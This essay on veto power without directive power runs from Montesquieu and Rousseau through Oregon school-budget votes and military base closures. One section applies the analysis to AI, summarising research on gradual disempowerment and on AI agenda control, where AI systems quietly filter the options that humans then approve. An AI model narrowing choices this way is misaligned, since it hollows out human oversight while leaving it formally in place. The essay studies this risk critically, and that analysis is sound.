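# Veto power without directive power: what people keep when they can block decisions but no longer make them

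## What it means to hold a veto and nothing else

A veto is the power to stop a decision that someone else has proposed or taken. The word is Latin for "I forbid," and the best-known early holders were the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who could block the acts of magistrates and the decrees of the Senate. Veto holders usually have other powers too. The president of the United States, for example, can refuse to sign a bill, but he also commands the armed forces and nominates judges. Some veto holders lack directive power, the power to originate a decision or change its content, so they cannot replace a decision they refuse. Political theorists have argued since at least the eighteenth century over how much influence such people have. The question now also applies to people who accept or turn down plans and decisions drafted by AI systems.

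### Resolving and rejecting

Montesquieu, the French judge and political philosopher, distinguished the power to resolve from the power to reject in his account of England's government in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He defined the power to resolve as the right to ordain something on one's own authority or to amend what others have ordained, and the power to reject as the right to annul a resolution someone else has taken. Because resolving includes amending, a person who can rewrite even one clause of a law has some directive power. He added that a person who can reject may also have a right to approve, but that this approval only declares an intention not to reject. A king who signs a law has therefore let it through without helping to write it.

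Montesquieu thought a veto alone suited people who needed to defend their position but should not be trusted to write the rules. Hereditary nobles, he thought, would be tempted to serve themselves wherever someone could gain by corrupting them, so on those matters, particularly taxes, they should only be able to reject bills. The king needed a veto to stop the legislature from stripping him of his prerogatives, but in Montesquieu's view, letting him make laws as well would end liberty.

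*La doctrine publiciste française et la faculté d'empêcher* (2004) reconstructs a later dispute among French jurists over whether such a power counts as a share in making law. Raymond Carré de Malberg held that it does not. He drew on German monarchist doctrine, in which the ruler's assent turns a text into a command, and distinguished that assent from a veto, which he saw as mere resistance from outside the legislature. Charles Eisenmann replied that Montesquieu himself describes the executive as taking part in legislation through its power to prevent. If approving just means not preventing, a required assent and a veto are equivalent.

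Eisenmann seems right about the logic, with one practical exception. A holder who does nothing blocks a law that needs assent, but lets through a law that needs only the absence of an objection. Either way, the holder can influence what the law contains only by bargaining. A threat to refuse can win concessions, as when the United Kingdom secured a rebate on its payments to the European Economic Community in the 1980s by threatening to stall legislation. But this works only while the proposer needs the holder's agreement.

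Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the best-known description of this arrangement in *The Tribunate*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). By a tribunate he meant a body that guards the laws but has no share in legislative or executive power. He thought this made it stronger: "while it can do nothing, it can prevent anything from being done." Roman patricians who scorned the common people still had to bow to an officer of the people who could neither take the auspices (the rites that licensed public acts) nor judge cases. Rousseau warned that a tribunate even slightly too strong upsets the whole state, and that it becomes tyrannical once it takes over the executive power it should restrain. He proposed suspending it at intervals so that it could not build up power. Montesquieu also thought the Roman tribunes had too much power, because they could halt the execution of laws as well as their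 passage.

Jean-Louis De Lolme, a Genevan whose *Constitution of England* first appeared in French in 1771, observed that in most ancient free states the people could only approve or reject what the magistrates proposed. He called the exclusive right to propose "the initiative" and thought it was the power that mattered, which left the people a "mere passive and defensive share" in legislation. England, by his account, had reversed this arrangement. Parliament framed the laws, and the king could accept or refuse them but not change them.

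### Proposer, veto holder and reversion

Rousseau and De Lolme could disagree so widely about the same power because its strength depends mainly on who proposes and what happens after a refusal. Suppose two friends eat together every Friday. Ana picks a restaurant, Ben may say no, and if he does, they eat whatever is in Ana's fridge. Ana is the proposer (political scientists also say "agenda setter"), Ben is the veto holder, and the fridge is the reversion, meaning what happens if the proposal fails. If the fridge holds a good stew, Ana has to offer something Ben likes better than stew. If it is almost empty, she can propose nearly anything. Ben has the same right to refuse in both cases, but it gets him less when the fridge is almost empty. The reversion is often the status quo, but not always. When voters reject a budget, the result may be last year's budget or no money at all.

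The same dinner shows how a veto differs from similar powers. If Ben mentions that he feels like noodles, he is advising, and Ana may ignore him. If he can answer "pizza, but at the place by the station" and that settles it, he is amending. If he chooses which friend picks the food next month, he is electing a proposer and has no say over any particular Friday. If he can dismiss Ana from the job, she may choose more carefully, but her choice for tonight stands. Citizens of a democracy usually have several of these powers at once, and the others can make up for a weak veto. For example, legislators who fear the next election have a reason to propose things that voters like.

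Vetoes also differ in who holds them. One person can hold a veto, as a tribune or an American president does, though two-thirds of each house of Congress can override the president. A minority can also hold one, under a rule that lets fewer than half the members of a body block a decision. A leading theorist of the minority veto was John C. Calhoun, the nineteenth-century South Carolina politician. In a passage quoted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?*, he asked that every interest in the country either share in making and carrying out the laws or be able to block their enforcement. The online forum Liberty Matters (2021) discusses this theory alongside his other legacy, the defense of slavery as a "positive good." The two are connected, because the slaveholding South was the interest he most wanted to protect.

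A whole electorate can also hold a veto, and voters regularly use this power. Democracy International (2026) lists eight optional referendums in Switzerland in 2024 and 2025 and five in Liechtenstein in 2024, as well as votes in Italy and Slovenia.

What a veto can do also depends on when it can be used. Swiss voters can stop a law before it takes effect, while Italian voters can strike down laws already in force. The advantage of a late veto is that its holder has seen what the decision does. But by then people have hired staff, signed contracts and come to rely on the decision, so undoing it is harder than preventing it would have been. In the extreme case, the proposer acts first, and refusing afterwards is useless or too damaging. Some vetoes can only delay a decision. Under the French constitution of 1791, Louis XVI could hold up a law for a few years, after which the legislature could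 enact it without him.

### Why the question arises with AI

De Lolme wrote that English kings kept calling Parliament because they needed money, and that a Crown that did not depend on its people would have stopped long before. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. Firms needed workers and states needed the taxes that workers paid, and this need protected people alongside explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. If machines become more competitive than people at most work, including making decisions, managers and officials come under pressure to involve fewer people, and those who resist lose their places to those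 who do not. A government that lives on taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens well. People might try to use the state to defend their economic position, but companies that profit from automation can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. All of this can happen without any AI system plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues call the process gradual disempowerment and think it could become effectively irreversible.

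The premise that formal power depends on economic need is open to doubt. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. But these countries still depend on the labor of younger citizens, so the treatment of retirees is weak evidence about a state that needs hardly anyone's labor. No country has been in that situation, so for now the argument is a forecast based on a plausible mechanism.

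Leaders also need people to carry out their decisions, and those people have a kind of unwritten veto because they can stall or refuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warned that a perfectly obedient bureaucracy run by AI would let leaders avoid human checks.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, describes a condition in which people keep formal authority, which could include written vetoes, but have lost effective influence. Its test of meaningful human agency is whether people can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A bare veto lets people challenge decisions but not shape objectives. The analysis also distinguishes the influence people have at a given moment from the chance that they lose it permanently. This distinction is useful for judging vetoes because people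 with little day-to-day influence might still be able to refuse the particular steps that would make their position permanent.

### How every vote can survive while influence goes

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, aims to make this kind of erosion measurable. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach collective decisions. The basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a question if they agree. A coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. In a five-person committee under simple majority rule, any three members are decisive, which makes ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and composition of the minimal ones. The end state to watch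 for is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices.

They identify three ways human agency erodes. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee loses two of its five seats, any two of the remaining three members can decide. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If two AI systems get votes alongside the original five people, a majority becomes four out of seven. Only five of the 35 possible four-member coalitions are then entirely human.

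The third route, AI agenda control, need not change these numbers. An AI system shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. Suppose the committee must choose a site for a clinic, and an AI system cuts twelve possible sites to two. All five members would have preferred the same one of the dropped sites, but they never see it, and they vote unanimously for the better of the remaining two. Five people have still cast five votes, the same ten minimal coalitions exist, all of them human, and the members were free to reject both sites. As Boudreaux put it in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, the AI casts no vote, and people do not know about the options it excludes. A veto gives little protection against this, because the committee can refuse only what it sees. The committee would need directive power to add a site, and its members would have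 to suspect that something was missing before they asked for the full list.

People have long filtered each other's options. In De Lolme's Geneva, the General Council of citizens could consider only what the Council of Two Hundred had approved, and the Two Hundred could consider only what the Council of Twenty-Five had approved. Boudreaux worries that giving AI control would be hard to reverse. The AI systems would have to decide to return power, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing the systems from many institutions would be costly and complex. The warning signs he suggests include how often people override an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide. An override rate near zero can mean either that the recommendations are good or that people have stopped checking them.

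### Three questions about a bare veto

A veto may not last. In 1707 Geneva's citizens obtained a law under which their General Assembly would meet every five years, but at the first of these meetings, in 1712, they voted to abolish the meetings forever. The magistrates had prepared the proposal in secret and surprised the assembly with it, and De Lolme reports a common suspicion that they also rigged the count. The opposite problem arises with Rousseau's tribunes, whose veto can grow into a power to do more than block decisions.

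A veto holder has to know enough about a proposal to decide whether to block it. De Lolme thought that members of a large assembly would not bother to study a law, because each knows that one vote will hardly change the result. A single veto holder has a stronger reason to study each proposal, but less time to do so when there are many of them.

A veto can stop both harmful decisions and necessary ones, and its value depends on how bad the outcome is when a proposal is blocked. The power to refuse may also have value apart from its results. The philosopher Philip Pettit counts the ability to contest decisions, alongside elections, as part of how a people controls its government. It is less clear whether the ability to contest decisions would still amount to control without elections.

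## Oregon school budgets: what a proposer gains when voters can only say no

In the 1970s and 1980s, many school districts in Oregon could keep their schools open all year only if local voters approved the budget. School officials proposed a figure that voters could accept or refuse but not change. If they refused, the district could raise only as much property tax as the state constitution allowed without a vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) gives a simplified version of the rule, in which this amount, called the reversion, depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6 percent a year. A district that had spent little in 1916 therefore had a very low reversion, regardless of its current costs, and in many districts the reversion was zero.

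If voters rejected a budget, officials could hold another vote, but the law limited the number of votes in a year, and a district that ran out of money had to shut its schools. In September 1987, The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported nine such closures since 1976. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal saw that even rare closures could shape every budget, because voters knew that rejecting one might close their schools.

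### The arithmetic of a bad reversion

Take a single voter first. She has an ideal level of spending, v, and judges every other level by how far it lies from v in either direction. If she refuses the budget, spending falls to the reversion, q, which is below v, and she ends up v − q short of her ideal. She will accept any budget that leaves her no further away than that. The highest one lies as far above her ideal as the reversion lies below it:

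v + (v − q) = 2v − q

A superintendent who wants more than 2v − q asks for 2v − q. If he wants an amount between v and 2v − q, he asks for that amount and gets it. Suppose that v is 100 and the superintendent wants 200.

| Reversion if she refuses | Budget the superintendent asks for | Her distance from her ideal, whether she accepts or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 10 |
| 40 | 160 | 60 |
| 0 | 200 | 100 |

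As with Ben's Friday dinners, the same right to refuse is worth less when the reversion is worse. The voter will then accept a larger budget, and the superintendent asks for the largest she will accept. This leaves her no better off than if she had refused, so he gets the whole benefit of the agreement. The model assumes that an indifferent voter says yes, but a cautious superintendent could ask for a dollar less. The voter would propose a budget of 100 if she could, and the superintendent would spend 200 if he did not need her consent. Her veto prevents nine-tenths of the extra spending he wants when the reversion is 90, and none of it when the reversion is 0.

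Real voters may mind a closed school much more than a high tax bill, in which case the superintendent can ask for even more than 2v − q. He needs half the voters, so he asks for the largest budget that half will accept. If all voters judge budgets by how far they are from their own ideal, the voter with the middle ideal decides the result. Romer and Rosenthal show that with less regular preferences, the decisive voter can change as the reversion changes.

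They illustrate the problem with a highway department that has to demolish an old bridge to build a new one. If replacing the bridge is worthwhile at all, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same new bridge whatever the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

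In the model, voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without asking them, a consequence Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse." In the example, a law that let the district spend 90 without a vote would cut the final budget from 200 to 110. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill then before Congress that would have made federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years. They suggested that if Congress badly wanted a program to survive, a reversion of zero could help the agency that ran it get a larger budget. Raising the amount the district can spend without a vote helps the voter only until it reaches her ideal of 100. If the district could spend 120 without a vote, she could block any increase but could not bring spending down to 100.

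The voter never refuses in these examples, because the superintendent never asks for more than the voter will accept. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, conclude that nobody can tell from the number of vetoes how much a veto matters. An observer in Oregon who saw only approvals could not tell whether the veto had held spending to 110 or let it reach 200.

Refusing and waiting for a better offer does not help the voter either, as long as everyone knows what everyone else wants. Cameron and McCarty present a proof by the political scientist David Primo. In the last round the superintendent offers 2v − q, which is worth the same to the voter as the reversion. She gains nothing by waiting for that offer, so she accepts the same one in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Primo found that the result also holds when the bargaining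 has no last round.

### What Oregon's districts did

Romer, Rosenthal and several coauthors tested the model on districts that held budget votes in 1971. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal 1982) reports that the earlier studies in this series explained spending better when they accounted for the reversion than when they assumed that spending followed the middle voter's wishes. The effect was strongest where the reversion was too low to keep schools open.

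Their own analysis covers 111 districts, which proposed spending an average of $957 per student. They estimate that schools could not operate on a reversion below about $211 per student (standard error about $39). Districts with reversions just below that threshold proposed spending about 14 percent more than districts just above it, after adjusting for income, tax costs and the number of students per family. This fits the idea that officials gained from the threat of closure.

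Voters seem to have overestimated the danger of rejecting a budget because they overlooked state aid. A district that lost its vote still received this aid, which averaged $229 per student. If voters had counted it, nearly all districts would have been above the threshold. But spending patterns suggest that voters behaved almost as if the aid did not exist, so officials could add it to local spending without cutting local taxes. Ladha and colleagues inferred this from budgets and did not ask voters what they knew. If they are right, expecting a bad reversion weakens a veto even when the actual reversion is better.

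Above the threshold, proposals rose by about 0.19 percent for each 1 percent increase in the reversion, whereas a simple version of the model implies that they should fall. Uncertainty about who will vote could explain this, since the model then allows proposals to either rise or fall, but that also makes the model harder to refute. So the Oregon data support a jump at the point where schools would close much better than they support the smooth relationship in the table.

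Voters also rejected budgets far more often than we would expect if officials knew their wishes. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget on the first vote, while 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three, and 4 needed four.

Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the model to officials who are unsure about turnout and can hold several votes. In this version, officials should start high and ask for less after each defeat. But of the 42 districts that lost their first vote in 1971, 16 asked for the same amount again and three asked for slightly more. The average request fell only from $985 to $973 per student. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that officials learned from the size of a defeat.

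They suggest that officials may instead have expected different people to vote the second time. In a Michigan district that the economist Daniel Rubinfeld studied, voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one. Turnout was higher in the second vote, especially among women with school-age children. If a first defeat makes school closure seem imminent and brings out the people who fear it most, officials have less reason to compromise.

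Officials also may not want more spending than voters do, especially when an elected board makes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal replied that people who care enough to run for a school board may want unusually high spending. There is some evidence from New York. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year, of which 142 lost their first budget vote. Large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted. Officials in small districts may be closer to their neighbors, or ambitious administrators may seek jobs in large ones. Either way, the damage from a low reversion depends on how much the proposer's preferences differ from the veto holder's.

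### Raising the reversion

Comparisons between districts have a weakness, because those that spent little in 1916 may differ from the rest in ways that still affect their budgets. In May 1987, Oregon voters approved a constitutional amendment that changed the reversion. The amendment, known as the safety net, let a district levy as much for operating costs as it had the year before (*Section 11a*, 50 Constitutions). For a district with no tax base, this raised the local part of the reversion from zero to the previous year's levy.

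In *The twilight of the setter?* (2017), Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used this change to test the model again and found that the safety net, which lasted until 1990, sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison because the state changed the rule for every district at once. Other things were changing too, including Oregon's weak economy, but the result is what the model implies.

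Voters used their stronger veto, and by September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts were running on the safety net, according to The Christian Science Monitor. After Hillsboro voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, the district cut 50 teachers and stopped funding sports. Critics began calling the safety net a "safety noose" because last year's money did not cover this year's costs. Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, counted 48 districts on the safety net by May 1989. One of the worst off, in Josephine County, had no music, art or physical-education teachers. The model measures how well voters get what they want, so it does not count the loss to students, who could not vote.

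The legislature then asked voters to weaken their own veto. In 1989, 100 districts still had no tax base and needed voters to approve a levy every year. A proposed amendment would have given these districts permanent tax bases that could grow by up to 6 percent a year without a vote. Voters rejected it, with 59 percent against, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. Their refusal is compatible with the model, in which a higher reversion helps voters only up to the level of spending they want. A tax base that grows by 6 percent a year can exceed that level.

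### When the proposer has to guess

The basic model treats the budget as a single number and assumes that the superintendent knows v. In practice, proposers can bundle measures or move in small steps, and they often know more than voters about what a proposal will do. But they may know less about what voters will accept, which makes a veto more valuable.

Suppose the reversion is 0 and the superintendent wants 200. He knows only that the voter's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from just below 0 to 200. If he asks for 200, only a voter with an ideal of at least 100 will agree, so he fails at least half the time. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, solve this problem for a proposer whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from his ideal. His best single offer is two-thirds of what he wants, about 133 here. A voter whose ideal is 100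 accepts it and ends up 33 away. If the superintendent had known her ideal, he would have asked for 200 and left her 100 away.

Some voters gain nothing from this uncertainty. A voter with an ideal of 50 refuses 133 and gets 0, although she and the superintendent would both have preferred 50. A voter with an ideal of 190 accepts 133 but would have preferred the 200 that a better-informed superintendent would have proposed.

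The superintendent can often do better by offering a range. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, find conditions under which a proposer does best by letting the veto holder pick anything between the reversion and the proposer's own ideal, which they call full delegation. One sufficient condition is that, within that range, higher ideal points for the veto holder are no more likely than lower ones. The example meets this condition, so the superintendent expects to lose less from compromise than from refusals. He should let the voter choose any budget from 0 to 200, and she picks 100.

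If the proposer thinks the veto holder probably wants almost as much as he does, he worries less about a refusal and offers a narrower range, sometimes only his own ideal figure. A veto holder with a reputation for being agreeable can therefore expect fewer concessions. Full delegation also gives the veto holder some directive power, because she can choose any figure within a range, while voters given a ballot with one figure can only accept or reject it.

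The veto holder might also try to talk her way to a better offer. In 1989 the economist Steven Matthews studied a veto holder who can say anything without penalty before the proposer makes an offer. He found that she can credibly send at most two messages, roughly that the proposer's favorite is acceptable or that she wants a compromise. More precise claims are not credible, because she would have a reason to exaggerate. Proving her exact ideal would not help either, because the proposer would respond with an offer that left her indifferent between accepting and refusing (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, *From Design to Disclosure*, 2024).

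If the proposer can make repeated offers and asks for less after each refusal, a patient veto holder can hold out until the offer is close to her ideal. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) find that bargaining can go this way, but that the proposer can sometimes avoid this by "leapfrogging", or starting with an offer far from his own ideal.

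In their two-type example, the reversion is 0, the proposer wants 200, and the voter's ideal is either 80 or 120. A voter at 80 accepts at most 160, while a voter at 120 would accept 200 if she expected no better offer. If the proposer starts at 200 and then drops to 160, the voter at 120 waits for 160. So he starts with slightly less than 40. The voter at 80 accepts, because she expects nothing better later. The voter at 120 refuses, because 200 in the next round is no worse for her than slightly less than 40 now. The proposer learns from her refusal which voter he is facing, so he asks for 200 and has no reason to ask for less.

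With these numbers, leapfrogging is worthwhile only if the proposer thinks there is more than about a three in four chance that the voter's ideal is 120. Otherwise he risks giving up too much to a voter whose ideal is 80. Ali and colleagues find that both leapfrogging and steady concessions can arise in the same situation, so the outcome depends partly on what the two sides expect of each other. If those expectations favor the veto holder, the proposer can even do worse than if he could make only one offer.

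If the superintendent learns from polls or past votes that the voter's ideal is 100, he has no reason to offer 133 or a range. He asks for 200, and she is again no better off than if she had refused. Her legal power is the same as before, but she has lost the gain that came from his uncertainty. Even if he learns only that her ideal is at least 100, he can ask for 200 without risking refusal. Refusals also become rarer as his predictions improve, and an outsider could mistake this for growing agreement.

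### When today's result is tomorrow's reversion

Oregon's safety net tied each year's reversion to the previous year's levy. This protected voters from a sudden school closure, but it could preserve spending increases that officials had already obtained. Suppose a voter with an ideal of 100 approved a budget of 160 because rejecting it would have meant a reversion of 40. Under a rule like the safety net, her reversion the next year is 160. She can block any increase, but she cannot propose a cut, and the superintendent has no reason to propose one. If her ideal falls to 80, spending stays at 160. If it rises to 170, he can get her to approve 180, which becomes the new reversion.

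Inflation helps her, because the safety net fixed the levy in dollars. If costs rise by 4 percent a year and she refuses every increase, in about twelve years a levy of 160 will buy what 100 buys today, though the actual safety net lasted only three years.

A permanent veto holder can do much better when the other participants compete with each other. The economist Salvatore Nunnari studied this in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (2021), using a model in which a committee repeatedly divides a fixed sum. Each division stays in force until the committee agrees on a new one, and one member can veto any change.

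A member who can both propose and veto can increase her share over several rounds. Suppose Anna, Bert and Carla start with 34, 33 and 33, and a new division needs two votes, including Anna's. She proposes 60 for herself, 40 for Bert and nothing for Carla, and Bert agrees. That division is now the reversion, so Carla has nothing to lose. Anna offers Carla 10, takes 90 and leaves Bert with nothing. Bert will then accept even less in the next round. Nobody can reverse these steps without Anna's vote.

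Bert might refuse the first deal if he can see what comes next. Nunnari found that such foresight slows the process but does not stop it. In his model, the veto holder eventually gets almost everything, whatever the starting division. His laboratory experiments supported the main predictions. But the veto holder in this model can also make proposals, and she gains more slowly when she has fewer chances to propose. Oregon's voters could not propose a budget, and they had no rival proposer to bargain with.

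## Military base closures: a legislature that limited itself to yes or no

In 1988 the United States Congress chose to limit itself to a yes-or-no decision similar to the one the law imposed on Oregon's voters for school budgets. It let an independent commission draw up a list of military bases to close and kept only the power to reject the whole list. Congress used versions of this procedure, called Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC), again in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005.

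For most of American history, presidents opened and closed bases with little interference. After the Defense Department closed many Second World War bases in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1977 requiring long studies and a waiting period before any large closure. Opponents could also challenge the studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), this effectively stopped the department from closing large bases in the United States.

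Congress could have drawn up its own list, but its members had strong reasons to protect the bases in their districts. Closing a base saves taxpayers everywhere a little and costs one district a lot. Suppose a legislature with 100 districts considers closing 60 bases, each in a different district. Each closure gains every district 1 but costs the district losing the base 50. If all 60 bases close, even the districts that lose one come out 10 ahead. But if one member gets her base off the list, her district comes out 59 ahead. Sparing it costs each of the other districts only 1, so she can win her colleagues' votes with small favors. If all 60 members do the same, no base closes and no district gains anything. A single vote on the whole list rules out these bargains. It probably also helped that members agreed to the procedure before they knew which bases would be on the list.

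### From the Pentagon's list to the vote in Congress

In the rounds from 1991 on, the secretary of defense sent a list of proposed closures to the commission, which could remove, change or add items. The president could then approve the commission's list as a whole or return it with objections. If he sent nothing to Congress by the deadline, the round ended. If he approved the list, Congress had 45 days to reject all of it. Unless Congress did so, the department had to start the closures within two years and finish them within six.

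Davis (2013) explains in *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures* that the law closely controlled the vote in Congress. It fixed the wording of a resolution of disapproval, except for the date. The armed services committees could not hold a resolution back for more than 20 days after the president submitted the list, and each chamber could debate it for at most two hours. These rules prevented amendments, but they also helped opponents of a list, because congressional leaders could not easily avoid a vote.

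Blocking the closures was still difficult. A resolution of disapproval needed the signature of the president, who had just approved the list. If he vetoed it, opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. If Congress did nothing, the closures went ahead.

Members introduced ten resolutions of disapproval over the five rounds. Five came to a vote, and all five failed by wide margins.

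| Vote | Chamber | To reject the list | To let it stand | Share voting to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, on the 1988 list | House | 43 | 381 | 10% |
| 1991 | House | 60 | 364 | 14% |
| 1993 | Senate | 12 | 83 | 13% |
| 1995 | House | 75 | 343 | 18% |
| 2005 | House | 85 | 324 | 21% |

A member whose district was not on the list had little reason to oppose it, whatever its quality, so these margins do not show that members had studied the lists and agreed with them. But the procedure did close bases, and each round cut the department's infrastructure by about 5 percent on average, measured by replacement cost, according to Tilghman (2025), in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*.

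Congress also kept some directive power over what went into the lists. It required the lists to fit a 20-year plan for the size of the armed forces. In the 1990s it told the secretary of defense to set criteria for choosing bases, and for 2005 it set the criteria itself, in law. Military value took priority over savings and the effect on local economies.

Congress has at times used a similar procedure, called fast track, for trade agreements. Congress sets negotiating goals in law, the president negotiates, and both houses then vote on the agreement without amending it. The main difference is that a trade agreement fails if Congress does nothing, while a list of base closures takes effect.

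### Why giving up amendments can produce better information

Congress also knew much less about military bases than the Pentagon did. Tilghman quotes a hypothetical example from a 2020 Pentagon report, in which an installation has 14 battalion headquarters, each with 20 percent of its space to spare. The spare space adds up to room for nearly three more headquarters, but no single building can fit another one. A legislator who saw only the total could easily overestimate how many more battalions the installation could take.

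Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked why a legislature would give up the right to amend when it knows less than the people making the proposal. They had in mind the House of Representatives, which often votes on committee bills under a "closed rule" that forbids amendments. If the House can amend, it will use what it learns from the committee's bill to write the policy it prefers. The committee therefore has a reason to write a bill that reveals only part of what it knows, and less reason to study the subject. Under a closed rule, the committee can get a result closer to its own wishes, so it has more reason to become informed.

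A small example shows what the legislature gains and gives up. The outcome is the policy it adopts plus a shock of 0 or 10, each equally likely. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, and its loss is the square of the distance from 0. An expert knows the shock but prefers an outcome of 1, so he has a bias of 1. The legislature cannot judge his proposals individually, so it must accept them all or refuse them all.

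If the legislature refuses, policy stays at 0. The outcome is then 0 or 10, so the loss is 0 or 100, an average of 50. If the legislature could set the policy itself without knowing the shock, it would choose −5. The outcome would be −5 or 5, for a loss of 25 either way. The expert proposes 1 when the shock is 0 and −9 when it is 10, so the outcome is always 1 and the legislature loses only 1.

If the expert has a bias of 6, the outcome is always 6 and the legislature loses 36. A legislature with only a veto still accepts, because it would lose 50 by refusing. But it would lose only 25 if it could choose a policy itself without the expert's information. The loss from accepting is always the square of the bias, so a legislature that can decide for itself should accept an expert with a bias of up to 5, while one that can only refuse will accept a bias of up to about 7.

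A closed rule rewards the expert for studying. Suppose that he now has to work to learn the shock, and that the legislature can see whether he has done so. The legislature can also now infer the shock from an informed expert's proposal. If it refuses a proposal, policy stays at −5, the best it can choose without knowing the shock, as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model. An expert with a bias of 1 who learns nothing faces outcomes of −5 or 5 and loses 26 on average. If he learns the shock and the legislature can amend, it sets the outcome to 0 and he loses 1. If it cannot amend, he gets exactly what he wants and loses nothing.

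Learning the shock is therefore worth 25 to him when the legislature can amend and 26 when it cannot. If doing the study lowers his payoff by 25.5, he does it only under a closed rule, and the legislature then loses 1 instead of 25.

An expert with a bias of 6 would also mislead a legislature that could amend. If he admits the shock is 10, the legislature sets the outcome to 0, which is 6 away from what he wants. If he convinces it the shock is 0, the outcome is 10, which is only 4 away. A legislature that expects this cannot learn anything useful from him.

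In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the shock can be any number between 0 and 1. Under an open rule, which allows amendments, even a small bias makes the committee's signals vague. Their formulas imply that the legislature does at least as well under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, when the committee's bias is below about 0.16. Between about 0.16 and 0.20, giving up amendments helps only if the committee would not otherwise study the subject. Above about 0.20, the legislature should keep the right to amend. So a closed rule makes sense when the committee wants nearly the same things as the legislature and there is a lot to learn.

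The informational theory explains only part of what Congress did with military bases. Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu describe it as one of three leading approaches to congressional committees, alongside one based on vote trading and another based on parties. The commissioners' job was to study the bases, so they hardly needed a ban on amendments to get them to do it. Lack of information explains well why Congress let someone else write the list, but vote trading better explains why Congress stopped itself from amending it. Vote trading would have been a problem even if every member had known everything about every base.

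### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate who recommends a project. She picks her own favorite if she has studied the options. Otherwise, she approves his recommendation, because an option she picked at random might be much worse. In that case he has real authority, even though she has the formal right to decide.

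Suppose her favorite project is worth 100 to her and his is worth 60 to her on average. She manages to study the options 20 percent of the time, and he does so 90 percent of the time. She makes the choice herself in 20 percent of cases and approves his in 72 percent. In the other 8 percent, neither knows enough to act. Before subtracting the effort of studying, she can expect 20 from her own choices and 43.2 from his, or 63.2 in all.

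A superior with many decisions to make, or little time for each, studies fewer of them and loses real authority. But if she checks more and overrules her subordinate more often, he gains less from finding good projects and makes less effort to look for them.

Aghion and Tirole's superior has more than a veto, because she can replace her subordinate's recommendation with a project of her own. If she could only refuse, she would never want to in this example, since his favorite project is worth something to her and refusing it would leave her with nothing. She would get 54 on average (90 percent of 60) no matter how much she knew. Studying the options would help her only if some of his recommendations were worse than doing nothing. A veto holder therefore gains from learning that a proposal is harmful, but she gains from learning that a better one exists only if she can persuade the proposer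 to change it.

Once Congress received a list of bases to close, it had the formal power to reject the list but only 45 days to examine it. It could not replace the list with one it knew to be better.

### The expensive round of 2005

Earlier rounds had mostly aimed to save money as the Cold War ended. In 2005, with American forces fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon used the procedure to reorganize the military. The one-time cost of carrying out the round rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mainly because of construction that the original plans had left out.

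Before the House voted, the commission's report called the Pentagon's estimate of $49 billion in savings over 20 years "vastly overestimated." The estimate counted as savings the cost of soldiers who would only move to other work, which would not reduce total spending. House members could not remove the most expensive projects from the list, and 324 members voted to let the whole list stand.

Lucian Niemeyer, a later assistant secretary of defense, said that the department had deliberately used the round to renew its facilities and that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the cost. The department, which proposed the closures, seems to have moved away from the goals of Congress, which could veto them. But Congress had contributed to the problem by ranking savings below military value in its own criteria.

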